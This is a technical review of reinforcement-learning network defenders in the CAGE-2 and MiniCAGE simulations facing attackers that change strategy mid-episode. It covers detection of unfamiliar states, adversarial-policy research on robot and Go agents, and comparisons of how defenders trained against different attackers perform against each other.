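# Reinforcement-learning defenders against attackers who change strategy mid-episode

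## Background: a trained defender and a changing attacker

A reinforcement-learning defender is a program that learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to protect a system against an opponent. Most of the direct evidence comes from network defence, where the opponent is an intruder that spreads from machine to machine, and the defender inspects, cleans and resets machines to contain it. What the defender learns depends on the attackers it trains against. If an attacker changes strategy partway through an attack, the defender may face situations that its training never covered, and it receives no signal that the strategy has changed.

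### How a defender learns

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the system is in some state, the learner (the "agent") picks an action, the system moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. In a network, the state would include which machines the attacker controls, an action might be to reset one of them, and the reward might be a penalty for every machine the attacker still controls. A run of steps from a starting point to an end is an episode. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy over many episodes to raise the total reward.

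The usual mathematical form is the Markov decision process. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, define it by four parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The value of a state under a policy π is the reward the agent can expect from there onwards:

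V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The best policy is the one with the highest value. A reinforcement-learning agent does not need to know T or R in advance, because it can learn from the transitions and rewards it experiences. But the definition assumes that T and R stay fixed, and an attacker who switches strategy breaks that assumption.

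Most defenders in this field learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that stores the policy in a neural network and keeps each update small. Training is normally offline, meaning it finishes before the defender is deployed and the policy does not change afterwards.

A network defender also cannot see directly which machines the intruder holds, only signs such as alerts and traffic. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this by adding a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. An ideal agent would keep a belief, which is a probability for every possible state given everything it has seen and done. At each step it would use T to predict the probability of each new state, then reweight those probabilities by how likely the new observation is in each state.

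### The attacker as part of the environment

Two agents act on a network under attack, so the next state depends on both. Write P(s′ | s, a, b) for the probability of reaching s′ when the defender does a and the attacker does b. If the attacker picks b by a fixed rule, with probability π_A(b | s) in state s, then averaging over the attacker's possible moves gives

T(s, a, s′) = Σ_b π_A(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

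The left-hand side no longer contains b. The attacker is now part of the environment's dynamics, so ordinary single-agent methods apply. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note more generally that an opponent that does not learn leaves the environment Markovian, even if it acts at random by a fixed rule.

*Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) represents CAGE-2, a well-known network-defence simulation, as a POMDP in which the attacker follows a fixed strategy. The paper concludes that an optimal defence exists because the model does not change over time.

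That defence is optimal for one T. A different attacker rule in the sum changes T, even if every machine and program on the network stays the same. The defender's belief also becomes less accurate, because the belief update uses T. Le and Stadler approximate the belief with a particle filter, which simulates many possible next states and keeps those that reproduce the observation the defender received. If the real attacker does something the simulated one never would, the filter may find no state to keep.

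*Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) treats the attacker's strategy as a hidden part of the state, drawn from a probability distribution. A defender can then infer from its observations which strategy it is facing. The model has no rule by which that strategy could change during the episode. A modeller could add one, such as a small chance per step of moving from strategy A to strategy B, and the enlarged problem would be stationary again. This works only if the modeller can list the strategies and reasonably estimate the chance of a switch, and a real attacker has good reason to use an unlisted strategy or switch at a different rate.

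### Four kinds of change

"A changing attacker" can mean four different things, and results about one of them do not automatically hold for another.

In the mildest case, the attacker is unfamiliar from the first step. The defender trains against strategy A, then faces strategy B for a whole episode that starts with a clean network. It can use the opening steps to identify the attacker, and that identification stays correct because the strategy doesn't change mid-episode.

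An attacker can also switch between episodes, keeping one strategy throughout an encounter and using another in the next. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues mention wildlife and fishery protection, where attackers vary their behaviour over frequent encounters to make it harder for guards to predict. The defender's expectation of the attacker's strategy is then out of date, but if each episode starts afresh, the defender has no damage from the previous strategy to deal with.

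When an attacker switches strategy mid-episode, the effects of the old strategy remain. The attacker may already hold a dozen machines that the new strategy alone would never have targeted, and the defender has placed its traps and spent its effort against the old strategy. The defender therefore has to respond to the new strategy from a state shaped by the old one, with fewer steps left to notice the switch.

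Finally, the attacker may learn continuously, adjusting its behaviour a little after each step or episode, so there is no single moment of change for a detector to find. If the defender is also learning, each side keeps changing the problem the other has to solve, which researchers call the moving-target problem. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort opponents partly by whether they adapt smoothly or change abruptly.

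Few experiments isolate the mid-episode switch, so some of the evidence about it has to come from the other three situations. That evidence needs some allowance because those situations lack either the inherited state or the moment of change.

### The CAGE-2 network

The experiments that do isolate it use CAGE-2, the second Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation Challenge. CAGE-2 began as a competition organised by TTCP, a defence-research partnership of five countries. It ran from April to July 2022, and a team called CardiffUni won, according to TTCP's page, *cage challenge*. Researchers have kept using the environment since. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes it as one of the most popular for training a single defender, and runs its experiments on MiniCAGE, a faster version that fixes the bugs but otherwise behaves the same.

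The simulated network belongs to a factory and has 13 hosts in three subnets. The first subnet has five ordinary user machines. The second has three enterprise servers and the machine the defender works from. The third has three operational hosts and the operational server. The factory needs the operational server to run, and the attacker wants to disrupt it.

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the attack as a chain of five moves. The attacker discovers the machines on a subnet, scans one of them for services, exploits a weakness to get in, escalates its privileges to root (full control of the machine), and disrupts the service. The attacker begins every episode with root access on one user machine, User 0, and the defender can never remove it from that machine.

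The defender has 145 actions. Two need no target. Sleep does nothing, and Monitor scans the whole network for signs of activity. The other 143 come from applying 11 kinds of action to each of 13 hosts. Analyse inspects a host closely, and eight of the kinds set up different decoy services that waste the attacker's time. Remove clears out an attacker that has broken into a host but does not yet have root. Restore resets the host and works even against an attacker with root, but using it incurs a penalty.

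At each step, the defender sees a string of 52 bits, four per host. Two of the four describe activity on the host, and two describe how far the attacker has compromised it (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*, 2024). The string can mislead the defender, because a break-in can pass without an alert and simulated ordinary users set off false positives, as *Beyond CAGE* (2022) notes. It also leaves out most of the detail in the underlying state. The 52 bits allow about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ different observations, while Le and Stadler put the number of underlying states on the order of 10³⁹, though only a small part of either set ever comes up in play.

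All rewards in CAGE-2 are zero or negative, so a perfect score is 0. Potteiger and colleagues list the penalties as follows.

| Event | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Attacker has access to a user host or operational host (User 0 excepted) | 0.1 per host per step |
| Attacker has access to an enterprise server or the operational server | 1 per server per step |
| Defender restores a machine | 1 each time |
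| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 10 per step |

Published accounts of the penalty differ slightly. Kiely and colleagues count only machines where the attacker has root access, while Le and Stadler apply a penalty of 1 for every host in the operational subnet.

The last line of the table matters most. The defender loses 11 points for every step in which an attacker holds the operational server and disrupts it, before counting the machines taken on the way. Two such steps lose more points than CardiffUni's defender lost on average in an entire 100-step episode against either of the competition's two attackers. Le and Stadler quote those average losses from the leaderboard as about 14 and 17 points. Responding late at the operational server therefore hurts a defender's score more than losing user machines for a long while.

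### Meander, B_line and RedSwitch

The two attackers are scripts that share a goal but use different strategies. Meander starts with no information about the network. It explores one subnet at a time, trying to gain privileged access on every host there before moving to the next, until it reaches the operational server. B_line starts with information about the network and takes the shortest route to the server. Potteiger and colleagues say this information covers the full network, while *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* says it covers part of it. The competition also included an attacker called Sleep, which does nothing and tests whether a defender leaves the network alone when there is no attack.

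The two scripts call for different defences. Kiely and colleagues examined the actions of one of the strongest entries. It relied heavily on one type of decoy against B_line, which keeps to its planned route, but spread many types of decoy over the network and restored machines more often against Meander.

In the competition, each attacker kept its strategy for the whole episode, which lasted 30, 50 or 100 steps. The defender did not know which attacker it faced, and *Beyond CAGE* calls this one of the challenge's two main difficulties. This is still the first of the four kinds of change, in which the defender faces a different attacker from the first step onward.

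Potteiger and colleagues built an attacker, RedSwitch, that changes strategy mid-episode. It begins as Meander and switches once, to B_line, at a random step between 10 and 30. They argue that a real intruder may first explore quietly to learn the network's layout, then launch its full attack when it knows enough. They used RedSwitch to test a defender that changes its own policy in response to the switch. A defender that identified Meander at the start and never updated that identification did markedly worse.

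RedSwitch is simpler than the scenario it is meant to represent. A random timer triggers the switch from Meander to B_line, regardless of what Meander has discovered, and B_line's knowledge of the network is built in. An attacker that waited until it had learned enough would tend to switch at moments that suited it, perhaps just after taking an enterprise server, and those moments could be worse for the defender than a random step. RedSwitch also switches in only one direction, between two strategies already available to every CAGE-2 researcher. In a 100-step episode, at least 70 steps remain after the switch, which favors a defender that needs time to react. A practical advantage of the design is that the experimenters know the exact step of the switch, so they can measure how long a detector takes to flag it.

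### What a detector has to decide

A situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a policy if it was rare or absent in the data on which the policy trained. Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, make this exact for single steps of experience. A transition consists of a state, the defender's action and the state that follows, where "state" in practice means the 52-bit observation, since the defender has nothing else to go on. The transition is OOD if its probability in the training data is below a threshold ρ:

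Pr((sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) → sₜ) < ρ

Suppose the training record contains a certain observation and action 1,000 times, followed by observation X 900 times, Y 98 times, and Z twice. The step to Z then has an estimated probability of 0.002, so a monitor with a threshold of ρ = 0.01 flags it, while one with ρ = 0.001 does not. A step to an observation that never followed in training has an estimated probability of zero, so any positive threshold catches it.

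At every step, the detector decides whether the new observation is a plausible consequence of the previous observation and the defender's last action. It has to do this while the episode is running, without seeing the attacker's actions or knowing whether the attacker will switch strategies at all.

This is a narrower question than whether the attacker has changed strategy. Rare events can occur in a noisy simulation without a switch, and the monitor raises a false alarm whenever it flags one. It can also miss a switch at first, because B_line and Meander use the same scans and exploits, and for a few steps the new strategy may do only what the old one might have done. The detection delay is the number of steps between the switch and the alarm. Raising ρ makes the monitor more sensitive, which can shorten the delay but causes more false alarms.

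The defender also can't tell from an alarm which strategy the attacker has switched to. Samaddar and colleagues therefore run two tests, one in which the defender has a policy trained against the new strategy and one in which it has never encountered that strategy.

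## Why a strategy switch produces unfamiliar states

The attacker's rule is part of the transition function T, so a strategy switch changes what the defender experiences. The possible size of that change depends on how much the old and new rules differ.

### From the attacker's rule to the defender's transitions

Let σ₁(b | s) and σ₂(b | s) be the probabilities that the attacker chooses action b in state s under two different strategies. Substituting each for π_A in the earlier formula for T gives two transition functions, T₁ and T₂, with the same P. The state s must include everything the attacker's choice depends on, such as which machines the attacker has already scanned.

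In Hernandez-Leal and colleagues' version of the value formula, the transition function takes both sides' actions and stays fixed, and the opponent's policy is a separate term. Their reward function also depends on the opponent's action, so a strategy switch can change the defender's reward in a state without changing the state itself. This happens in CAGE-2 when an attacker that already controls the operational server begins to disrupt it.

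Total variation distance is the standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes:

D(p, q) = ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)|

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. Subtracting one transition function from the other gives

T₁(s, a, s′) − T₂(s, a, s′) = Σ_b [σ₁(b | s) − σ₂(b | s)] P(s′ | s, a, b)

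Now take absolute values, sum over every next state s′ and halve the result:

D(T₁, T₂) ≤ ½ Σ_b |σ₁(b | s) − σ₂(b | s)| Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, b) = D(σ₁, σ₂)

The last step holds because the probabilities of the next states add up to 1. So in any state, the defender's transition probabilities change by at most as much as the attacker's rule does.

The distribution over states often changes by less than the attacker's strategy does. Suppose an attacker scans with probability 0.7 and exploits a machine with probability 0.3, and the switch changes these probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6. Each has changed by 0.3. If an exploit succeeds half the time, the chance of losing the machine at that step rises from 0.15 to 0.30, so the distribution over which machines the attacker holds changes by only 0.15. If the exploit always fails against that machine, this distribution doesn't change at all.

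The bound applies to true states, but a CAGE-2 defender sees only a 52-bit observation. Two strategies can produce the same observation while different machines are compromised. What happens next can then differ by more than the two rules differ at that step, because the attacker's earlier actions left the network in different states.

### How small differences add up

A difference of a few percentage points per step can add up, because each step starts from the state where the previous one ended. Suppose two copies of an episode are identical up to the step of the switch. The attacker keeps σ₁ in one copy and changes to σ₂ in the other, while the defender follows the same policy in both.

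*When to Trust Your Model* (2019), a paper on reinforcement learning with a learned simulator, shows that the gap between the two state distributions at one step is at most the gap at the previous step plus the difference in transitions at the current step. The copies start with no gap, so after t steps the gap is at most tδ, where δ is the largest difference in transitions at any single step. *CLARE* (2023), a paper on inferring rewards from recorded behaviour, keeps the separate difference for each step and averages it over the states that one of the two processes visits, so steps at which the strategies would act alike add nothing to the total.

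A slightly tighter limit comes from an argument in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced a forerunner of PPO. Let the two copies share their random draws, arranged so that the two attackers choose the same action as often as possible. If the rules differ by at most α in every state, the attackers agree at each step with probability at least 1 − α, and until they first disagree the two copies are in exactly the same state. The probability that they have parted within t steps is therefore at most

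1 − (1 − α)ᵗ

The original argument concerns two versions of a learner's policy, but it holds for any single agent whose policy changes while everything else stays fixed. With α = 0.02, the limit is about 45% after 30 steps, 64% after 50 and 87% after 100.

These are upper limits, and an episode comes closer to them the longer the network retains the effects of each action. If the new strategy has a 2% chance per step of seizing a server that the old one would never touch, and nobody resets the server, the gap reaches the limit exactly. If the defender regularly resets machines, the two copies can return to the same state.

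If we instead compare against an episode in which the attacker used σ₂ from the start, the gap already exists at the moment of the switch, because the old strategy has left machines compromised. After the switch, the attacker follows the same rule in both episodes, so the gap can't grow if the defender's policy is also the same. It shrinks only as the traces of the old strategy disappear.

So just after a switch, a policy trained against the old strategy still encounters states like those it was trained on, and it moves away from them as the episode continues. A policy trained against the new strategy may be furthest from its training states right after the switch, when the defender would most naturally start using it.

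### New transitions, new frequencies and inherited states

Total variation measures how much probability has moved, but not whether it moved to states the defender has seen before or to new ones. The shift has three separate effects on a defender, which a network of five machines is enough to show.

The attacker can take three user machines (U1, U2 and U3), an enterprise server (E) and the operational server (O). A sweeping attacker takes all five in that order, while a direct attacker takes only U1, then E, then O. If we ignore the defender's moves, we can treat the state as the set of machines the attacker holds. The attacker begins by sweeping and then switches to the direct strategy. After the switch, it targets the next machine on the direct route that it doesn't yet hold.

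| Switch happens after | States that follow | New to a defender trained on the sweep | New to a defender trained on both strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | {U1, E}, {U1, E, O} | Both | Neither |
| U2 | {U1, U2, E}, {U1, U2, E, O} | Both | Both |
| U3 | {U1, U2, U3, E}, then all five | Neither | Neither |

After the attacker switches strategy at U1, a defender trained only on the sweep faces a new transition from a familiar state, {U1}, because U2 always fell next in its training. In principle, training against the direct attacker as well would have covered everything that follows.

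New frequencies arise when a state that was rare in training becomes common. Suppose 99 of every 100 training episodes were sweeps and one was direct. The defender has encountered {U1, E}, so a monitor that looks for transitions absent from the training record raises no alarm. But the policy received few updates in that state, and a poor response there barely reduced the total training reward because the state was so rare. If attackers switch to the direct route in most episodes, the defender loses points to that poor response in most episodes.

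The switch after U2 produces inherited states such as {U1, U2, E}. This set occurs under neither strategy alone, because the sweeping attacker never reaches E without U3 and the direct attacker never takes U2. Training on both strategies, one per episode, therefore doesn't help. Correctly identifying the new attacker doesn't help either, because U2 was never compromised while the specialist policy for the direct attacker was being trained. Samaddar and colleagues found this problem in CAGE-2, where the defender kept encountering unseen states after changing policy unless it first restored the affected machine.

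The number of inherited states grows quickly with the size of the network. With k user machines taken in a fixed order, a switch can produce 2(k − 2) sets that neither strategy reaches alone (2 in the example, 6 with five user machines). If the sweep takes the user machines after U1 in random order, the count becomes 2(2ᵏ⁻¹ − 2), or 28 with five. A designer could cover these states by training against switching attackers, but the training would have to include many switching points and orders of attack.

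Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, measured how trained policies perform when they start from states that another policy produced, in a setting with no opponent. They trained 160 controllers for simulated robots, using four algorithms and four kinds of robot body. One controller ran the robot for a while, and then another took over. They used handover points only from the first controller's highest-scoring runs, so a competent controller could have carried on from each one.

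Humanoid robots trained with PPO failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests. When they took over from other PPO humanoids, which differed only in the random seed used for training, they failed from 81.6% of the states the others had reached. Each controller had learned to balance by holding the robot's upper body in its own posture and often could not recover from another controller's posture. Performance improved as training included starting states from more of the other controllers, which suggests that the robots failed because these states had been missing from their training.

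The PPO controllers for Ant, a four-legged robot, failed much less often than the humanoid's. They failed from about 3.5% of the states they inherited from one another, against a baseline of about 1%. An inherited state is therefore dangerous mainly when a few wrong moves have severe consequences. A humanoid can fall over, which ends the episode, but a CAGE-2 defender can usually restore a machine and carry on. The humanoid figure thus probably overstates the danger for most of the network, though less so when the attacker is close to the operational server.

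Lan and colleagues also recorded the controllers' estimates of future reward from each state. For humanoids trained with another algorithm, soft actor-critic, the average estimate was 590 on their own states. On states inherited from other soft actor-critic controllers, it was 103 where the robot went on to fail and 305 where it went on to succeed. The estimate fell even when the robot succeeded, so a drop indicated an unfamiliar state but not necessarily failure.

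### A switch is not the same event as an unfamiliar state

The switch after U3 does not change which machines are captured, because the sweeping attacker and the direct attacker both take E next. No method that uses only the set of captured machines could detect it. The switch is harmless here only because both attackers want the same thing from that point on. If the new strategy disrupted the operational server where the old one would only have occupied it, the set of captured machines would be the same, but the losses would be far larger.

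Samaddar and colleagues found a similar overlap in CAGE-2, where the Meander and B_line attackers lead the defender through some of the same states, but Meander's states are more varied because it moves at random.

Unfamiliar states also occur when the attacker has not switched strategy. Samaddar and colleagues built their training record from 10,000 episodes of 100 steps (a million steps) for each attacker and set the monitor to flag only transitions missing from that record. In 1,000 new episodes against each attacker with no switch, the monitor flagged at least one transition in 15 episodes against Meander and in 1 against B_line.

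These rates are low, but if switches are rare, most alarms can still come from episodes without one. Suppose 1 episode in 100 contains a switch from Meander, every switch triggers an alarm, and 1.5% of the other episodes trigger one too. Then 1,000 episodes would produce 10 alarms from switches and about 15 from other episodes, so only about 40% of alarms would indicate a real switch. The other 15 might still be useful, since the defender's policy has no experience of those transitions either, but changing to a policy for a different attacker would be the wrong response to them.

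### An opponent that pushes a network off distribution

So far "unfamiliar" has meant rare or absent in a record of states. A neural network policy turns each observation into internal numbers, called activations, and then into an action, without consulting such a record. It may treat a new observation much like an old one. But *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gave an early demonstration that an opponent's behaviour alone can disturb those activations.

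The experiments used two-player games between simulated robots, such as a penalty shootout, sumo wrestling, and You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. The "victims" were policies that other researchers had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million steps against older versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained a new opponent, the "adversary", against it with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. The adversary received a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing. It could affect the victim's observations only by moving its own body, and it could not read the victim's network.

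This is the attacker-as-environment idea turned around, with the frozen victim as part of the adversary's environment.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It never stood up, but lay on the ground in contorted positions while the runner fell over by itself. In the sumo game between humanoids, where falling means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary did worse than normal opponents.

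The victim must have been losing because of what it saw, rather than because the adversary was getting in its way, since it did better when it couldn't see the adversary. The researchers "masked" the victim by replacing its view of the opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting position, and left everything else alone. In You Shall Not Pass, the masked victim won 99% of its games against the same adversary. It did worse in ordinary play, where a normal opponent's win rate against it rose from 47% to 78%.

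The researchers then measured how unusual the activations inside the victim's network were against several opponents. They recorded 128 activations per step for 20,000 steps against each opponent. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, a probability density made of 20 overlapping bell-shaped clusters, to the activations from games against one normal opponent. They used this model to calculate how likely other activations were, with held-out games against the same opponent as the benchmark. Activations against the adversary were the least likely of all. Activations against other normal opponents were almost as likely as the benchmark in most types of game, but in humanoid sumo they were as unlikely as those against an opponent moving at random.

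Unfamiliar activations alone were usually not enough to beat the victim. The random opponent also pushed activations far off distribution, nearly as far as the adversary did. Yet it won less than 1% of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass, as did an opponent that didn't move. These two opponents won often only in the penalty shootout, where they won 30% to 50% of games. The adversary won because training had steered it towards the particular unfamiliar inputs that made the victim act badly.

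For a network defender, this separates two kinds of strategy switch. RedSwitch changes to a script that nobody optimised against the defender, so it is more like a new normal opponent than the adversary. The change may disturb the defender's activations a little or a lot, depending on the environment. An attacker that can practise against a copy of the defender could instead choose its second strategy for the damage it does. In the robot experiments, each adversary used one policy throughout the episode, so the victims never faced a state left behind by a different opponent.

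### What later work confirmed and corrected

The robot victims were well trained but not exceptional, and a stronger policy might have had no such weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings strong enough to beat the best human players, yet it lost to amateurs. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Here too, strangeness alone was not enough to win, as several simple, hard-coded odd strategies mostly failed against a version of KataGo that the researchers had protected from an earlier attack.

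The Go work also suggests that activations may go off distribution in only a few channels rather than broadly. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, and at layer 26 they differed strongly in only a few channels. Such a position might well look ordinary under a density model fitted to all the activations. KataGo's win forecast gave no useful warning either. It typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often changed only one move before KataGo lost the ring. By contrast, the humanoid controllers' expected reward did fall in the states that defeated them.

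Unfamiliarity does not seem to be the whole problem, because KataGo could still be beaten after practicing on the attack positions. Its developers started a small share of its training games from such positions, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the retrained program never lost to the original adversary. After further training against the new KataGo, however, the adversary won 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy. The researchers then ran nine rounds in which adversary and defender trained in turn. A newly trained adversary still beat the final defender in 81% of games at a moderate search setting, and its training took less than 5% of the computing power used to train that defender.

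Most positions in any game of Go are not exactly in KataGo's training data, yet it plays nearly all of them superbly, so unfamiliarity in that sense does not explain why it failed against the varied ring attacks. Human players find the different versions about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had not learned a general way to handle ring-shaped groups, and counting how often a position or a similar one came up in training would not have revealed this. Counting is more informative in CAGE-2, which has far fewer distinct observations than Go has positions, but it would run into the same problem on a larger computer network.

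More recent experiments extend the attack to agents that aren't the victim's opponents. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders in the strategy game StarCraft II and in a driving simulator. The bystanders took no direct part in the victims' task and influenced them only through the shared environment, yet they cut the victims' win rates by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft maps, and by 80% and 40% in two driving scenarios. For a network defender, T likewise depends on every other agent on the network, including ordinary users, so a change in any agent's behaviour can shift it.

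Peng and colleagues rewarded the bystanders both for damage to the victims and for delay to their task. A car can earn that reward by blocking the road without confusing anybody, so the drop in win rates, unlike the masking test, doesn't separate the effect of obstruction from that of misleading observations. The same ambiguity affects a network defender's score after a switch. B_line reaches the operational server sooner than Meander does, so even a well-prepared defender would lose points to it. To measure how much of the loss comes from unfamiliarity, an experimenter has to compare the defender with one trained against the new attacker.

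## How defenders trained against one attacker perform against another

Measuring how defenders perform against unfamiliar attackers requires training several defenders, each against a different attacker, and testing every defender against every attacker. This is not yet standard practice. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security, looking for common faults. One was failing to allow for non-stationarity, meaning changes in the task's dynamics over time. Two reviewers judged each paper separately, settled their disagreements, and concluded that 23 papers failed to mitigate non-stationarity, 13 dealt with some of it, and 30 either handled it adequately or had a task without it. The most common omission concerned other actors in the environment, as when a paper on network defence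 assumes a fixed attacker.

Only 7 of the 66 papers deal with autonomous cyber defence, so the figure of 23 in 66 is not a failure rate for network defenders. The others cover subjects such as malware, intrusion detection and software testing. The reviewers also excluded multi-agent learning and pure game theory, where researchers are more likely to let both sides adapt.

### Three defenders on MiniCAGE

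McFadden and colleagues trained PPO defenders on MiniCAGE against B_line only, against Meander only and against a mixture of the two, then tested each defender in all three conditions. MiniCAGE merges the decoys into one action per host, so the defender chooses from 53 actions rather than CAGE-2's 145. The table gives average scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Trained against | Score against B_line | Score against Meander | Score against a mixture |
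|---|---|---|---|
| B_line | −19.0 (−20.9 to −17.2) | −104.1 (−120.7 to −87.6) | −61.4 (−70.5 to −52.3) |
| Meander | −79.0 (−97.2 to −60.9) | −61.0 (−74.7 to −47.3) | −70.2 (−83.5 to −56.9) |
| Mixture | −40.2 (−47.1 to −33.4) | −79.2 (−86.5 to −71.9) | −60.2 (−65.8 to −54.7) |

The B_line specialist's average loss rises from 19.0 points against B_line to 104.1 against Meander, while the Meander specialist's rises only from 61.0 against Meander to 79.0 against B_line. Training against Meander seems to transfer far better, but these increases reflect the attackers' difficulty as well as the mismatched training, because Meander is the harder opponent here even for its own specialist.

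Holding the attacker fixed separates the two. Against Meander, the B_line specialist loses 43.1 points more than the Meander specialist does. Against B_line, the Meander specialist loses 60.0 points more than the B_line specialist does. The remainder is the 42.0-point gap between the two specialists when each faces its own attacker:

B_line specialist, moving to Meander: 85.1 = 42.0 + 43.1

Meander specialist, moving to B_line: 18.0 = −42.0 + 60.0

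Both specialists do much worse against the attacker they weren't trained on. The drop appears larger for the Meander specialist, but the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure.

Kiely and colleagues found that the two attackers call for different uses of decoys and Restore, which may explain why neither specialist transfers well. A defender trained only against B_line has had little reason to guard machines off the direct route. One trained only against Meander has usually had time to clean up the user machines before the operational server was in danger, but B_line threatens the server too soon for that.

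Changing who moves first within a step can also break these policies, even when the attacker follows the same rule. In a separate test, a defender trained to move first lost 17.2 points on average in that order but 72.7 when the attacker moved first. A defender trained for the attacker-first order lost 15.8 in that order, so the wrong training added about 57 points to the loss, close to the Meander specialist's shortfall against B_line. The opposite mismatch added less than 4 points.

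### Whether training on both attackers helps

McFadden and colleagues conclude that the mixed-trained defender beats both specialists in mixed tests and in tests against the attacker the specialist wasn't trained on. The results support the second claim. Against B_line, the mixed-trained defender loses 40.2 points, while the Meander specialist loses 79.0. Against Meander, the mixed-trained defender loses 79.2 points, while the B_line specialist loses 104.1. The intervals don't overlap in either comparison.

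Against the mixture, the mixed-trained defender has no clear advantage over the B_line specialist. It scores −60.2 and the specialist −61.4, and its interval lies entirely inside the specialist's. Mixed training doesn't improve the worst case over the Meander specialist either, since the worst average is −79.2 for the mixed-trained defender and −79.0 for the Meander specialist.

Which defender is best depends on how often each attacker appears. If a share p of attackers use B_line and the rest use Meander, the expected losses are

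B_line specialist: 19.0p + 104.1(1 − p)

Meander specialist: 79.0p + 61.0(1 − p)

Mixed-trained defender: 40.2p + 79.2(1 − p)

On these averages, the mixed-trained defender does best only when p is between about 0.32 and 0.54. The B_line specialist does better above that range, and the Meander specialist does better below it. An even split falls inside the range, near its upper edge.

The paper does not define a mixed attacker, so it is unclear whether the attacker changes between episodes or within them. The scores are consistent with a change between episodes. The three defenders score −61.4, −70.2 and −60.2 against the mixture, close to the averages of their scores against B_line and Meander, which are −61.6, −70.0 and −59.7. Drawing one attacker per episode with equal probability would produce this pattern. If the attacker switched partway through an episode, the defender would face states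 that neither attacker produces alone, and there would be no reason to expect scores so close to the average.

Always using the right specialist would lose 40.0 points on average if the attackers were evenly split, about 20 fewer than the mixed-trained defender. Identifying the attacker correctly would therefore help a lot, but the size of the gain may depend partly on these particular defenders. The competition's PPO baseline lost about 22 points to Meander in 100-step episodes, while the Meander specialist here loses 61. The experiment illustrates the pitfall McFadden and colleagues meant it to show, but it is a poor guide to how much a strong defender would lose.

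### Stronger defenders and a slightly different attacker

*Beyond CAGE* reports an older result for stronger defenders, six competition entries that had all trained against both B_line and Meander. The best of them did only slightly worse for not knowing which attacker it faced. Summed over both attackers and all three episode lengths, it lost 57.1 points, while a defender built for comparison lost 54.7. The comparison defender saw the network without false or missing alerts and always ran the specialist for the attacker it faced.

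They then tested the six defenders on RandomMeander, an attacker none of them had encountered. Meander keeps a list of the machines it has exploited and doesn't exploit them again, even if the defender has since cleaned them. The researchers made RandomMeander by removing this rule. The table shows average points lost over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The last three rows are simple baselines that don't use learning.

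| Defender | Lost to Meander | Lost to RandomMeander | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Ensemble (a vote among five ensembles) | 19.5 | 26.8 | +7.4 |
| Ensemble (a vote among seven PPO policies) | 19.8 | 26.3 | +6.5 |
| Transfer Learning (one policy, trained in stages) | 18.2 | 24.7 | +6.4 |
| Transfer Learning with action embedding | 24.3 | 27.0 | +2.6 |
| Tuned PPO (one policy, half its episodes against each attacker) | 22.8 | 37.5 | +14.7 |
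| HPPO (one policy picks the action, another the target) | 57.9 | 42.1 | −15.8 |
| Restore after every alert | 192.6 | 175.2 | −17.4 |
| Random actions | 566.4 | 428.2 | −138.3 |
| No action | 972.4 | 794.0 | −178.4 |

RandomMeander is a less efficient attacker than Meander because it wastes turns on machines it already holds. All three baselines lose less to it, but five of the six trained defenders lose more. The researchers attribute this partly to the fact that RandomMeander retakes machines it has lost. Against Meander, a machine that the defender has restored tends to stay safe, so a policy could learn to stop monitoring it.

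The table probably understates how many points defenders lose because an attacker is unfamiliar. Nobody trained a defender against RandomMeander, but one would presumably lose less to it than the Meander-trained defenders lose to Meander, just as the baselines lose less to RandomMeander than to Meander. The damage is still modest, since all the trained defenders except HPPO lose fewer than 40 points, while the best baseline loses 175.

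HPPO improved, and the researchers suggest it was less closely tuned to each attacker's behavior. It was also by far the weakest of the six against Meander. A policy that has learned little specific to Meander loses little when Meander changes, so a small drop in score doesn't by itself show that a defender is good.

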